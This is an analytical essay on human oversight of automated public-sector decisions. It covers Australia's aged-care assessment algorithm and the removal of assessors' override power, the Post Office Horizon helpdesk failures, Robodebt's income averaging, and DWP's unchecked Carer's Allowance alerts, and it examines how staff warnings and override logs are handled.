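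Any of these channels might get Mrs Hale the right budget, but whether the next person in her situation gets the right one too depends on who reads the assessor's report and whether the system's designers hear about it.

### How Australian assessors lost the override

In Australia, an assessment delegate from the assessor's own organisation makes the formal decision. Delegates without clinical training can approve only entry-level home support, equipment and home modifications, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care assessor portal user guide 10 assessment delegate processes* (2026). Mrs Hale's Level 3 would therefore go to a clinical delegate.

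In May 2025, official guidance still allowed assessment staff to accept or adjust the IAT's result. According to HelloCare's *Algorithms overriding clinicians* (2025), the guidance encouraged them to consider the older person's goals and add their own recommendations, and the software had override buttons.

By the end of October this had changed. On the eve of the launch, officials phoned the assessment organisations with prepared talking points, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing later released. Assessors could now override the IAT only to recommend residential care or certain short-term help, such as end-of-life care or a programme to regain lost abilities. For ongoing home support, they had to accept the algorithm's level. The new assessment manual used changing Level 3 to Level 4 as an example of what assessors should not do. The talking points also ruled out an exception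 for First Nations people, although assessors could choose culturally appropriate tests.

Sources differ on when the government decided this:

- Before the 2024–25 budget of May 2024: The Medical Republic reports that the Senate inquiry heard this date for the removal of the override. But in the testimony it quotes, Greg Pugh of the department linked that budget to the decision to use an algorithm. Asked who had removed the override, he said only that the decision was "made by government".
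- Between May and November 2025: this is what the change in guidance suggests. On 14 October an official sent Pugh notes on the override, which explained that delegates had to follow the criteria in the Aged Care Rules.
- 1 November 2025: the ban took effect on this date, whenever the government had decided on it.

If the earliest date is right, ministers had decided a year before the May 2025 guidance to remove the power it described. The testimony doesn't establish that they had, because a government can adopt an algorithm and keep the override, as the department did in its trials. Taylor Fry, the consultancy that reviewed the 2023 trial data, understood that further testing would help determine how far a human decision-maker kept the final say.

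The department told assessment organisations that the change was based on clear legal advice, because the Rules did not allow any other level. This explains why assessors had to comply, but the government had made the Rules and still needed to justify them.

### The government's case for consistency

The department said its reason was fairness between clients. Its main evidence was the gap Pugh had described to the Senate inquiry, with top-level approvals of 20 to 25 percent nationally but up to 60 percent in some jurisdictions. EconoTimes reports that the department also pointed out that funding is limited, so generous assessors in one region could leave less money for people elsewhere.

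Pugh's figures do not adjust for age or health, and some jurisdictions may have had sicker clients. But severe need would have to be more than twice as common there to explain the whole gap, so differences between assessors probably account for some of it. If the same assessors could override the IAT, they might move their clients back up to the levels they were used to, which would bring back the old inequality.

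An algorithm can be consistent but wrong. Suppose 100 people all need Level 5. Using their own judgement, assessors give 60 of them Level 5, 20 Level 4 and 20 Level 6. An algorithm gives all 100 Level 4. It treats people with the same needs equally, but underfunds all of them, whereas the assessors were right about 60. To show that the ban made funding fairer, the government would need to know how often the algorithm assigns the right level, which its trials did not test.

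The ban also leaves assessors with much discretion over the answers. One assessor may record that a man needs some help in the shower, and another that he can't shower without help. If the two answers lead to different levels, the inconsistency remains and is harder to see because both results come from the same algorithm.

Hal Swerissen, an emeritus professor of public health at La Trobe University, told SBS News that he welcomed standardised processes but that an algorithm would inevitably make some errors, which assessors should be able to override. The government's evidence shows that assessors varied widely when they set levels themselves. This is a good reason to check their overrides but a weaker reason to forbid them.

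### Two ways to read an override log

Assessors could still use the software's override button in permitted cases, but they had to give a reason. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing planned to monitor its use from 1 November. If overrides did not follow the guidance, officials would raise this with the assessment organisation as part of managing its contract, at first in a "supportive and educational" way. The ANAO puts the total value of these five-year contracts at A$1.5 billion, which gave the organisations good reason to keep their overrides within the rules.

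Suppose Mrs Hale's assessor had changed her to Level 5 anyway and typed that her husband was about to have heart surgery and would be unable to lift her. A contract manager would correctly conclude that the assessor had broken the guidance, while a designer could learn from the same note that the form had nowhere to record a carer's operation. Under the department's plan, a contract manager rather than a designer would follow up the override. The department also promised to monitor the algorithm's results and gave assessment organisations an email address for feedback, but an email about a worrying result is much harder to analyse than an override attached to the client's answers.

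What someone finds in the log can depend on how they sort it. In this invented example, assessors at two organisations are free to override results, and at both they override 25 percent of results for people with dementia and 2 percent of all others.

| | Clients with dementia | Overrides | Other clients | Overrides | Overall override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 100 | 25 | 100 | 2 | 13.5% |
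| Southside | 100 | 25 | 700 | 14 | 4.9% |

Northside overrides the system nearly three times as often as Southside, but only because half of its clients have dementia. If a designer sorts the 66 overrides by diagnosis, they will find that assessors at both organisations override the dementia results more than twelve times as often as the rest. A manager who ranks the organisations by their overall rate may instead send Northside's assessors for retraining.

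This pattern would justify investigating how the algorithm treats dementia. But as with Kentucky's bail judges, many overrides in the same direction wouldn't prove a fault, so clinicians would still have to assess some of these clients independently. Sometimes the contract manager's interpretation is better. If two Northside assessors had made nearly all the overrides, for clients with nothing in common, retraining them would be sensible.

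To allow either reading, the log has to include the original result, the replacement, the coded answers and a specific reason. "Clinical judgement" is too vague to explain the change. Someone also has to read the log, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's findings on oversight are not encouraging. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, he found that the department had failed to ensure that assessment organisations met the quality-control requirements in their contracts.

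Since November 2025 the log should contain almost no changes to ongoing home-care levels, even if assessors disagree with them, so the lack of changes can't be used to judge whether the results are right. Another Australian system shows how long a fault can last when the software gives staff no way to exercise their judgement. In 2022 a change in the law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a job seeker's payments for breaking the rules, but nobody added this step to the software, which went on cancelling payments automatically. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that the error went undetected from April 2022 to September 2023, when outside lawyers noticed it while advising on something else. There were no disagreements to count during that time because officials had not exercised their discretion.

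### When only a rejection needs a reason

Even where staff can override a result, the agency may make it easier to agree. The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends immigration decisions and enforcement action against migrants. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training material through freedom of information requests, and the Guardian reported on it in November 2024. Officials can accept a recommendation by clicking a button and confirming that the case is up to date on other systems, but they have to explain a rejection in writing. The Home Office responded to critics by saying that a person remains responsible for each decision.

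Suppose an official handles 40 recommendations in a day and doubts eight of them. If a rejection takes five minutes longer than an acceptance, rejecting all eight would add 40 minutes to her day. She rejects the three worst and accepts the rest. Her logged acceptance rate is 92.5 percent, which her manager may take as a sign that the tool works well, although she doubted a fifth of the recommendations.

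It is reasonable to ask an official why she rejected a recommendation, since her answer may reveal a fault in the tool or her own prejudice. But if she gives no reasons for the 37 recommendations she accepted, a reviewer can't tell which ones she examined and agreed with and which she accepted because she was busy. Allegheny County's mandatory label created a similar imbalance.

None of this proves that Home Office staff accept bad recommendations. To find out, someone would have to take a random sample of accepted recommendations and decide each case again from the file, without seeing the tool's recommendation.

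### Correcting the answers

While the override was closed, the Australian government made it easier for assessors to change their answers. Until June 2026 the software locked the form once the assessor had finalised it. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reports that a wrong answer could then be corrected only through a formal review, which could take up to 90 days. The department also had a 42-day correction procedure, but its button referred to changes in "care approval decisions", so it may not have unlocked the answers.

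Under the new procedure, which the department scheduled for 29 June, a delegate who finds a mistake or omission can return the form before making a final decision. The assessor amends the answers and the algorithm runs again. The delegate can then see both the original and the revised result, according to training material described by The Medical Republic. If the results differ, HelloCare reports, the assessor's manager decides which result is more appropriate.

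This helps if Mrs Hale's form still contains last year's answer about walking, but not if the problem is her husband's operation, which no coded answer covers. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the IAT, called the change "not really a fix" and thought it let the department avoid admitting a problem.

It makes sense for a manager to choose between the two results if the manager suspects that the assessor falsely deleted Mr Hale's help to get a higher level. With both versions on the screen, the manager can ask what changed in the house between them. If the first result did rely on a false answer, there is no good reason to keep it. In the same month, the department also began showing assessors more about how their answers affect the result, which should help them find honest mistakes but would also help anyone who wanted to manipulate the result.

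The designers could learn a lot from these pairs of forms. Suppose assessors make 1,000 corrections in a year and 400 of them concern the same question about walking. That question is probably confusing, since 400 people are unlikely to have been careless in the same place. The department will notice this only if someone counts the corrections by question. If it treats each one as a clerical slip, it will fix the 400 forms and leave the question unchanged.

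A correction also records the error as the assessor's, even when the rule is at fault. This fits the government's argument that the result depends on what assessors enter. An assessor who has answered honestly but thinks the rule is wrong has nothing to correct, so this channel does not record the objection.

### Passing the case to someone else

The October 2025 talking points covered what happens if the client, the assessor or the delegate disagrees with the result. The client or a registered supporter had 28 days to ask the department to reconsider the decision, but the talking points gave the assessor and the delegate no way to do so. Mrs Hale's assessor knew which fact the algorithm had missed, but he could only tell her about her right to ask for reconsideration and hope that she, who was sick, or her husband, who was awaiting heart surgery, would write the letter in time.

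The delegate couldn't do much more. The Medical Republic reports that Julia Atkinson, an official in the department, told the Senate inquiry that delegates were "a point of check and balance", there to make sure that assessors had filled in the tool as they were trained to. Senator David Pocock asked what the point of a decision-maker was if they couldn't change the result. Atkinson described the human decision as running the algorithm and confirming that the answers described the person accurately. A delegate could therefore catch an inaccurate answer, but had no power to act if the algorithm's rules were wrong.

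Egan (2026), in *Human oversight not part of IAT review*, reports that in June 2026 the government began a three-month review of the IAT that left out human oversight. On 2 July the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, conceded that there would be a way to review decisions in extenuating circumstances, according to AAP's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm*. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that the government would work out the details over the winter, and that the Senate passed an opposition bill to restore the override, despite Labor voting against it.

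In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), Rae suggested that the delegate would look at the algorithm's result and step in if it hadn't captured a complex set of conditions. But according to UA.News, summarising a Guardian report, the procedure announced the same month lets assessors refer wrong decisions to the department. If both accounts are accurate, the power to change a level ended up further from the client than Rae first suggested.

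Both arrangements have advantages. A delegate can phone the assessor the same afternoon and ask about Mr Hale's surgery. But if 50 delegates in different organisations each fix one such case, each may not realise that the others have done the same. The department would receive all 50 cases and could see the pattern, and it is responsible for the algorithm. But it would probably be slower, and its staff would have to judge the needs of someone they had never met.

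The pattern is useful only if somebody looks for it. Social Mag reports that the Ombudsman criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to detect faults. Referrals from assessors could easily be underused too. He also doubted that the July procedure was enough, and recommended that the law let delegates substitute their own decision whenever a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department merely noted this recommendation and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases, according to EconoTimes.

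The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people challenge aged-care decisions, was more positive. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that the network's chief executive, Craig Gear, called the new pathway "a sensible approach". But he wanted independent advocates to take part and thought the appeals route still needed clarifying. He also asked that the process allow for changes in a person's circumstances after the assessment, which would matter to the Hales.

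On 16 October 2026 the government announced a new route for closer review of certain decisions. It expects a route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, 14 months after assessors lost the override.

Much will depend on which cases count as exceptional. Rae called the people he had in mind "outliers", which implies that the algorithm is right about nearly everyone else. Someone with a rare combination of illnesses would fit this description. But if the algorithm gives slightly too little weight to dementia, the people it underfunds will be ordinary clients. Each assessor may decide that her case isn't unusual enough to refer, and the department will then receive few reports of an error that affects thousands of people. If the department accepted referrals for every doubtful level, however, it would bring back much of the discretion it set out to remove. It could at least ask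 assessors to report doubtful ordinary cases for its statistics, even if it changed only the exceptional ones.

### Calling the helpdesk

A worker can call a helpdesk without having the authority to change anything or a theory about what has gone wrong. They describe what happened, and the person who answers decides what kind of problem it is. In the British Post Office scandal, helpdesk staff got this decision wrong for years.

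From 1999 the state-owned Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon, built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most of its branches, entered their sales and regularly compared the cash in the branch with Horizon's figure. If the cash fell short of that figure, the Post Office generally expected them to make up the difference. It prosecuted hundreds of people over such shortfalls for theft, fraud or false accounting.

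A sub-postmaster with an unexplained shortfall could call a Post Office helpline for business questions or a Fujitsu helpdesk for technical ones. Fujitsu's support staff kept a log of known errors and their symptoms. They could pass a problem they didn't recognise to specialists, who examined the branch's data and could pass it on to the developers, who could change the code. But a call got that far only if the people who handled it suspected the software. If the first person thought the caller had miscounted the cash or entered a sale twice, they usually treated the report as an accounting problem and took it no further. The caller couldn't search the error log or see all the data behind the shortfall.

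Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, says he called the helplines 91 times about his shortfalls. A Fujitsu specialist looked into his case and found no sign of a system fault. The Post Office sued him, and in 2007 the High Court ordered him to pay about £26,000 plus legal costs of about £321,000.

Many sub-postmasters told the public inquiry that the helpline had assured them nobody else had the problem. Some handlers may have believed this. Suppose 30 branches call about the same fault in a year, and 100 handlers share the calls equally. The chance that a particular handler takes two or more of them is only about 4 percent, so almost every handler could truthfully say "I haven't come across this before". But to say that nobody else has the problem, they would have to search everyone's calls for the same symptoms, which is difficult if their colleagues have recorded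 the calls as mistakes by the branch.

People elsewhere in the organisation did know about faults. In his High Court judgment of December 2019 on the sub-postmasters' claim against the Post Office, Mr Justice Fraser examined the Callendar Square bug, named after a branch in Falkirk. It could make transactions disappear from some of a branch's terminals. In a 2006 email, a Fujitsu specialist wrote that the problem had "been around for years" and affected a number of branches most weeks. A sub-postmaster who called to report the same symptoms needed someone to connect his call with that knowledge.

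Another fault described in the judgment shows how a helpdesk can solve individual problems and still miss the cause. In October 2015 a sub-postmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record the transfer of £8,000 in cash to a small outreach branch. The screen didn't move on, so she kept pressing the key, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The recorded total was £32,000, which left her with an apparent shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu searched its data and found 112 possible instances of the same problem over about five years. In nearly all of them, someone had already corrected the branch's accounts. The corrections protected those sub-postmasters from a false debt, but each one also closed the case, so the fault was still there in October 2015.

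The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He found that a number of Post Office employees, including some senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. Yet the Post Office maintained the whole time that version was in use that its data were always accurate. Helpline staff who believed this had little reason to look for a software fault, because it implied that the caller had made a mistake or taken the money.

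## Why agencies fail to act on warnings from their own staff

A Post Office helpline handler could honestly fail to recognise a fault in Horizon. Staff working on Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, and Carer's Allowance, a British benefit for unpaid carers, recognised the problems and reported them, but both agencies carried on for years.

### How Robodebt created false debts

People on Australian benefits report their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's welfare payment service, and each fortnight's benefit depends on what they earned in that fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, began using the tax office's annual earnings figures to look for people who had under-reported their earnings. The department spread a person's annual earnings evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the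 person had reported, a method known as income averaging (National Anti-Corruption Commission, *Operation Myrtleford*, 2026).

Suppose Dan earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and spends the other 13 on benefits with no earnings. He earns $13,000 over the year, an average of $500 a fortnight.

| | Actual earnings | Earnings reported to Centrelink | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
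| 13 fortnights in work | $1,000 | None needed, as he was not on benefits | $500 |
| 13 fortnights on benefits | $0 | $0 | $500 |

Dan reported his earnings correctly, but the averaged figures make it seem that he hid $500 in each fortnight he was on benefits. If his benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar he earned above $100 (an invented rule), Centrelink would conclude that it had overpaid him by $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in total. The average is also $500 too low for each fortnight he worked, but this doesn't reduce the alleged debt, because he received no benefit then.

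Someone who really earned $500 every fortnight and reported nothing would have the same annual total as Dan. Averaging could therefore help officials choose cases to check, but it could not show which of the two owed money.

Centrelink asked people in Dan's position to prove that the average was wrong. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024), Centrelink had previously used its legal powers to obtain their payslips or bank statements. Now they had to find the records themselves, sometimes years later, and the averaged figure applied even if Centrelink's letter never reached them. The New Daily's *Massive failures robodebt rollout* (2023) reports that the scheme recovered more than A$750 million from over 380,000 people, and that several people took their own lives while Centrelink was pursuing them for false debts.

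### Warnings before the scheme began

Officials identified the legal problem before Robodebt started. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists several warnings from staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director there, called the proposal flawed because the law required officials to assess earnings fortnight by fortnight. In January 2015 his colleague Andrew Whitecross told Human Services that the proposal was inaccurate and probably unlawful. Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, was uneasy that nobody had tested the idea with policy or legal experts or with anyone outside the department.

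The proposal that went to cabinet ministers in March 2015 did not mention averaging or the legal obstacle, and the ministers approved it as a savings measure. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

### What compliance officers reported

Macdonald reports that Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland who worked on individual cases, wrote to her supervisor and the Compliance Help Desk in early 2016. She objected that staff had to raise debts while ignoring evidence that no debt existed, and wrote that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act".

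Her accusation was strong but easy to check. If Dan's file already contained a letter from his employer with the date he lost his job, an officer could see, without understanding the software or knowing how many other people had the same problem, that he had not earned $500 in the following fortnight.

A help desk can explain how to follow a procedure, but it usually has no power to decide that the procedure is unlawful. In February 2017 Taylor therefore emailed Kathryn Campbell, the secretary, or most senior official, of Human Services, who she worried was being misled about the scheme. She told Campbell that the way compliance staff assessed income had changed dramatically in the previous 18 months.

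The email didn't stop the practice either. The Canberra Times reports that Taylor's warnings went unheeded and that she retired in mid-2017 from a public service she considered callously indifferent to the people it served.

Taylor wasn't the only member of staff to object. GetUp's *Whistleblower* contains an account by an anonymous Centrelink worker, who said managers were directing staff to ignore errors caused by the data matching and not to help people who had appealed. GetUp was campaigning against the scheme, but it says the Guardian verified the account, which also resembles what Taylor had written a year earlier.

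The Community and Public Sector Union, which represented many Centrelink workers, took their concerns to a Senate inquiry in 2017. It said staff had warned the Department of Human Services about the scheme, and it criticised the loss of jobs and of human checks. A union can pass on concerns from members who are afraid to give their names. But this union was also in a long pay dispute with the department, so managers could easily dismiss its criticism as part of that dispute.

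### How the scheme survived the tribunal

People who disputed a debt could eventually appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could set aside the department's decision. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data alone could not prove a debt. He ruled the same way in other cases that year.

A ruling by Carney could cancel the debt in front of him but could not order Centrelink to stop averaging for everyone else. His rulings were also unpublished. The department could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, which published its decisions, but it didn't. Someone in Dan's position therefore had no easy way to find out that another person had already won with the same argument.

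The department's lawyers knew about the rulings, but the department had no reliable way of getting important ones to the people in charge. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended a system for identifying cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and alerting senior officials in both departments. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions on social security.

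Carney had put Taylor's practical objection in legal terms. A senior official who had read his ruling alongside her emails would have had both a legal reason to doubt the debts and a description of how staff were raising them.

### What later investigations found

By the end of 2016 the scheme was facing heavy public criticism, and in January 2017 Human Services paused the online version to improve it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April that the scheme complied with the law and government policy. According to The New Daily, Annette Musolino, the department's chief lawyer, later told the Royal Commission that the Ombudsman's report had reassured the department.

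However, officials had influenced what the Ombudsman knew. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled him. The Royal Commission had earlier found that she helped give him a false explanation of why her department no longer thought the scheme needed a change in the law. Macdonald reports that Wilson had herself raised concerns about averaging in January 2015, so staff who objected early did not always keep objecting. InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) reports that Jason McNamara, a senior official at Human Services, admitted trying to influence the Ombudsman's report when the department commented on it.

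Part of the Ombudsman's conclusion depended on what the departments had told him. A manager who didn't know this could reasonably have treated the conclusion as independent evidence against Taylor.

The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior adviser on such legal questions, advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish an overpayment without further evidence. Two months later, nearly four years after Taylor's first warnings, the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone. It later cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and repaid the money.

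The Royal Commission reported in July 2023. The following year the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Forty-two of the breaches were failures of care and diligence, and ten were failures of honesty or integrity. SBS News reports that Campbell was among the 12.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson, but none by four others, including Campbell and Musolino. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence. Most of the official findings therefore concern officials who failed to ask or answer questions, and only a few concern deliberate deception.

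### Carer's Allowance and the alerts nobody checked

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Carer's Allowance to people who look after a disabled person for at least 35 hours a week. In 2025–26 the allowance was £83.30 a week. Carers could also work, but if they earned more than £196 a week after tax and certain expenses, they lost the whole week's allowance.

Small amounts of extra pay could create large debts. A carer who earned £5 too much every week would have an extra £260 after a year and owe DWP £4,331.60. If DWP contacted her after four weeks, she would owe only £333.20.

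The tax authority, HMRC, alerted the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) when payroll data suggested that a carer had earned too much to receive Carer's Allowance. The government-commissioned *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) found that DWP examined only about half of these alerts between 2019 and 2024.

This was partly a deliberate choice. DWP had designed the alerts as a second check to find a certain value of overpayments, and it could meet its financial targets by investigating half of them. An algorithm selected the alerts that seemed most likely to uncover large sums. Stopping a debt at £300 would contribute less to such targets than finding one at £3,000, even though the carer is much better off when staff stop the debt early.

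From 2019 to 2024, DWP detected earnings-related overpayments for one in five Carer's Allowance claimants who also had paid work. The true share could have been considerably higher, because DWP left so many alerts unchecked. Total debt from Carer's Allowance overpayments from all causes rose from £150 million in 2018–19 to £250 million in 2023–24. But the average new overpayment fell from £1,471 in 2019–20 to £988 in 2023–24, which suggests that DWP was finding overpayments earlier.

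A member of DWP's staff had warned that alerts were going unchecked while carers ran up debts. In 2019 a parliamentary committee and the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, also reported on the problem. Sayce counts the whistleblowing and both reports among DWP's missed opportunities. DWP made some improvements, for example to its communications with carers, but did not produce an overall plan, and backlogs continued.

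### When DWP should have averaged

Another problem, besides the unchecked alerts, was how DWP treated the many carers whose earnings vary from week to week. The regulations allowed DWP to average their earnings, and the government's website told carers that this might happen, but not over what period. In 2020 DWP gave its staff much narrower guidance, which Sayce found inconsistent with the regulations. Staff said they never, or almost never, averaged anyone's earnings.

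A carer might earn £250 one week and £130 the next throughout the year, averaging £190 a week, which is under the earnings limit. She owes nothing if DWP averages her earnings over two weeks, but if it assesses each week separately, she loses the allowance for 26 weeks and owes £2,165.80. The regulations were too vague to settle every case like hers, but the guidance ruled out averaging even in cases where the regulations allowed it.

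DWP assessed earnings separately when the law allowed it to average them. Under Robodebt, Human Services made almost the opposite mistake by averaging earnings that the law required it to assess separately. In both countries, people who had been honest about irregular work could end up with a debt.

Sayce concluded that unclear rules and guidance, not widespread mistakes by carers, had caused the earnings-related overpayments. Carers could not report a change if they had no way of knowing that it counted as one. DWP often fined them anyway. In the year to March 2025, Carer's Allowance claimants received 46 percent of DWP's civil penalties, which are £50 fines for negligence.

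The government accepted 38 of the review's 40 recommendations, according to Public Sector Executive's *New review to support thousands of carers with debts*. DWP is reassessing cases from 10 April 2015 to 2 September 2025, according to its *Review of Carer’s Allowance Overpayments*. Centre for Care's *Accountability and action at last for unpaid carers with Carer’s Allowance overpayments* (2026) says that the minister's progress report in April 2026 dealt almost entirely with this reassessment, although the review had found much wider problems.

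### Were these algorithmic errors?

Robodebt's software did what officials had designed it to do, although people often describe the scheme as an algorithm that went wrong. It correctly divided $13,000 by 26 to get $500, but the rule that called for this calculation was bad. Dan's debt would have been just as false if an official had worked it out by hand. The Australian Public Service Commission counts an earlier manual programme as part of the scheme, so the trouble began before the online system. Automation mattered because it let Centrelink apply the bad rule to far more people, with much less chance that an official would look for payslips.

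The term fits Carer's Allowance even less well. Even when an alert correctly showed that a carer had earned more than £196 in a week, the carer could still run up a large debt because nobody read it. More accurate alerts would have gone into the same backlog.

The alert did not prove an overpayment, because staff still had to decide whether to average the carer's earnings and which expenses to deduct, such as a work uniform or paying someone else to provide care. DWP has now promised to check every alert. This should stop many debts from growing, but under the 2020 guidance, staff would also have wrongly told some carers sooner that they owed money. The department therefore had to correct the guidance as well as clear the backlog.

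An investigator who looked only for software faults could have confirmed that Centrelink's program divided correctly and that HMRC's alerts matched its payroll data, and still missed both problems.

### Savings targets and problems of "implementation"

DWP's financial targets are the clearest evidence that targets can affect which errors an agency corrects. Once staff had found enough overpayments to meet the targets, the department had less reason to open the remaining alerts. The targets did not measure whether carers received the right amount or learned of a problem in time to act.

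A warning that Robodebt's debts were false implied that the scheme's savings were false too. The Australian Public Service Commission found that many of the officials it investigated had focused on saving money by reducing welfare fraud and lost sight of the legal and ethical risks. Some of their agencies also valued "deliverers", managers who reliably carried out the government's priorities, and overlooked those managers' bad behaviour. In such a workplace, a person who asks whether a scheme is lawful may seem to be holding up everyone else's work.

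Managers could acknowledge that something was wrong without accepting this more serious criticism. The New Daily reports that Musolino told the Royal Commission there had been "massive failures" in the letters, the website and staff training, but no indication that Robodebt was unlawful. Those failures were real, and Human Services hired the consultancy PwC to help with operational problems. A clearer letter might have helped Dan send in his payslips, and better training might have helped staff explain the debt, but neither would have given Centrelink a lawful reason to assume he had earned $500.

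A department can rewrite a letter much more easily than it can abandon a scheme that ministers have approved and included in the budget. Managers may therefore prefer to believe that a problem is about communication, even if they are sincerely trying to solve it. DWP improved its communications after 2019, but this could help carers only where the department's rules were clear and lawful.

One way to tell the two kinds of problem apart is to ask whether the result would still be wrong if every letter were clear and every worker followed the instructions perfectly. Dan's result would still have been wrong. Taylor understood the procedure and correctly believed that following it was wrong, so more training would have made her better at following it without correcting the result.

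### When nobody has the whole picture

Taylor knew what happened in individual cases, while policy staff at Social Services knew that the law required a fortnightly assessment. Other officials knew how widely the system applied averaging. Karen Harfield, who headed customer compliance at Human Services, learned by about September 2016 that the system was averaging more people's income than intended, according to The New Daily's *Top staff ‘resistant’ to Robodebt overhaul* (2022). Someone who knew all three facts would have had good reason to stop the scheme.

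The Australian Public Service Commission found a split between technical, policy and legal experts. Some officials probably withheld important information from junior colleagues because it was controversial, even though those colleagues often had the most relevant expertise and were writing briefings for ministers. Human Services was repeatedly unwilling to share even basic information with Social Services.

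Sayce found a less deliberate separation at DWP, where one part of the department made decisions without learning about risks that another part could have identified. For instance, the computer systems for Carer's Allowance and Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, did not work together. Universal Credit falls by a pound for every pound of Carer's Allowance, so a carer who had been overpaid Carer's Allowance had often received too little Universal Credit. She could repay the overpayment in full and never get the Universal Credit that DWP owed her, unless she knew to ask.

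### Fear, futility and leaving

Researchers call it "voice" when employees speak up about a concern and "silence" when they keep it to themselves. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85 percent said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. Many feared being seen as troublemakers or damaging a relationship, and some thought speaking up would make no difference.

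In 2003, Linn Van Dyne, Soon Ang and Isabel Botero distinguished between workers who stay silent out of fear and those who stay silent out of resignation. Managers can't easily tell the two apart, because they hear nothing from either group. A promise that nobody will suffer for speaking up can help only those who are afraid. Workers who think managers will ignore them need to see that managers have changed something in response to an earlier report.

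Macdonald notes that public servants who gave anonymous accounts to the Royal Commission into Robodebt said they felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the public service. Several of the officials investigated by the Australian Public Service Commission called their workplaces hostile or resistant to criticism. These officials had an interest in blaming the culture for their own conduct, but the anonymous staff, who were not defending themselves, described something similar.

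These accounts are better evidence of fear than of reprisals. A worker who has seen a colleague humiliated in a meeting may keep quiet without anyone threatening her, leaving no dismissal or demotion for an investigator to find. Whistleblower protections may not help her much if she mainly worries about her next performance review.

Taylor gave her warnings repeatedly and under her own name, so fear cannot explain what happened to them either. The important question in her case is how managers respond to staff who speak up. In research published in 2012, Ethan Burris found that managers tended to see employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than those who supported it, and were less likely to back their ideas. Taylor had told her department that it was asking staff to commit fraud. If managers react as Burris found, more serious warnings may be less likely to get fair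 consideration.

Silence from managers can also mislead their staff. The Australian Public Service Commission heard that when senior officials did not reply to information they were sent, junior staff assumed the officials knew about the issue and had accepted it. But a senior official may never have read the email, in which case junior staff have stopped worrying about a problem their manager doesn't know exists.

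Employees can also leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that the people who care most about an organisation's quality may be among the first to go, which leaves fewer people to press for improvement. When Taylor retired, Centrelink lost a compliance officer who had spotted the fault and was willing to keep writing about it. Complaints may well fall after such people leave, and a manager could wrongly conclude that the scheme has improved.

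### Why managers may reasonably doubt a warning

Large reforms always bring complaints, and many of those complaints are wrong. Staff may dislike new software because it is unfamiliar or threatens their jobs. Compliance officers mostly see cases where something doesn't match, so they may overestimate how often the system is wrong. Some people flagged by Robodebt really had under-reported their earnings. DWP has a duty to recover public money it paid by mistake, and it could also point to a survey in which 92 percent of Carer's Allowance claimants were satisfied with its service.

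Managers may also have very little time for each warning. One official investigated by the Australian Public Service Commission received an average of 4,000 emails a month, or about 200 per working day. At two minutes each, these would take six hours and 40 minutes a day. Junior staff sometimes forwarded important emails without indicating that they were important. If Taylor's message was one of 200 that day, a manager could plausibly have missed it without wanting to hide anything.

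A heavy workload is a poor explanation for four years of inaction, though it is a fair one for missing a single email. Nearly all the officials who cited workload as an excuse to the Australian Public Service Commission were senior executives, who could have asked someone else to investigate. Taylor's objection would have been fairly simple to check. A small team could have calculated the debt in 100 cases with payslips on file, once from the payslips and once from the average. If the two results had usually agreed, managers would have had a good answer for her.

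They had also heard the same objection from several people. Policy officials, a compliance officer and a tribunal member had all objected to the use of averages, whereas mistaken complaints about a reform tend to be about many different things. In July 2017, the month Taylor left, a senior director at the tax office asked Human Services to stop using the tax office's data until the department could give an assurance about how it was using the data. On 20 July the barrister Peter Hanks told a conference of administrative lawyers that income averaging was unlawful. Macdonald reports that one of the department's lawyers was in the audience and sent Campbell a summary. The government kept raising debts from averages for another 28 months.

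## What complaints and reviews can show about a systemic error

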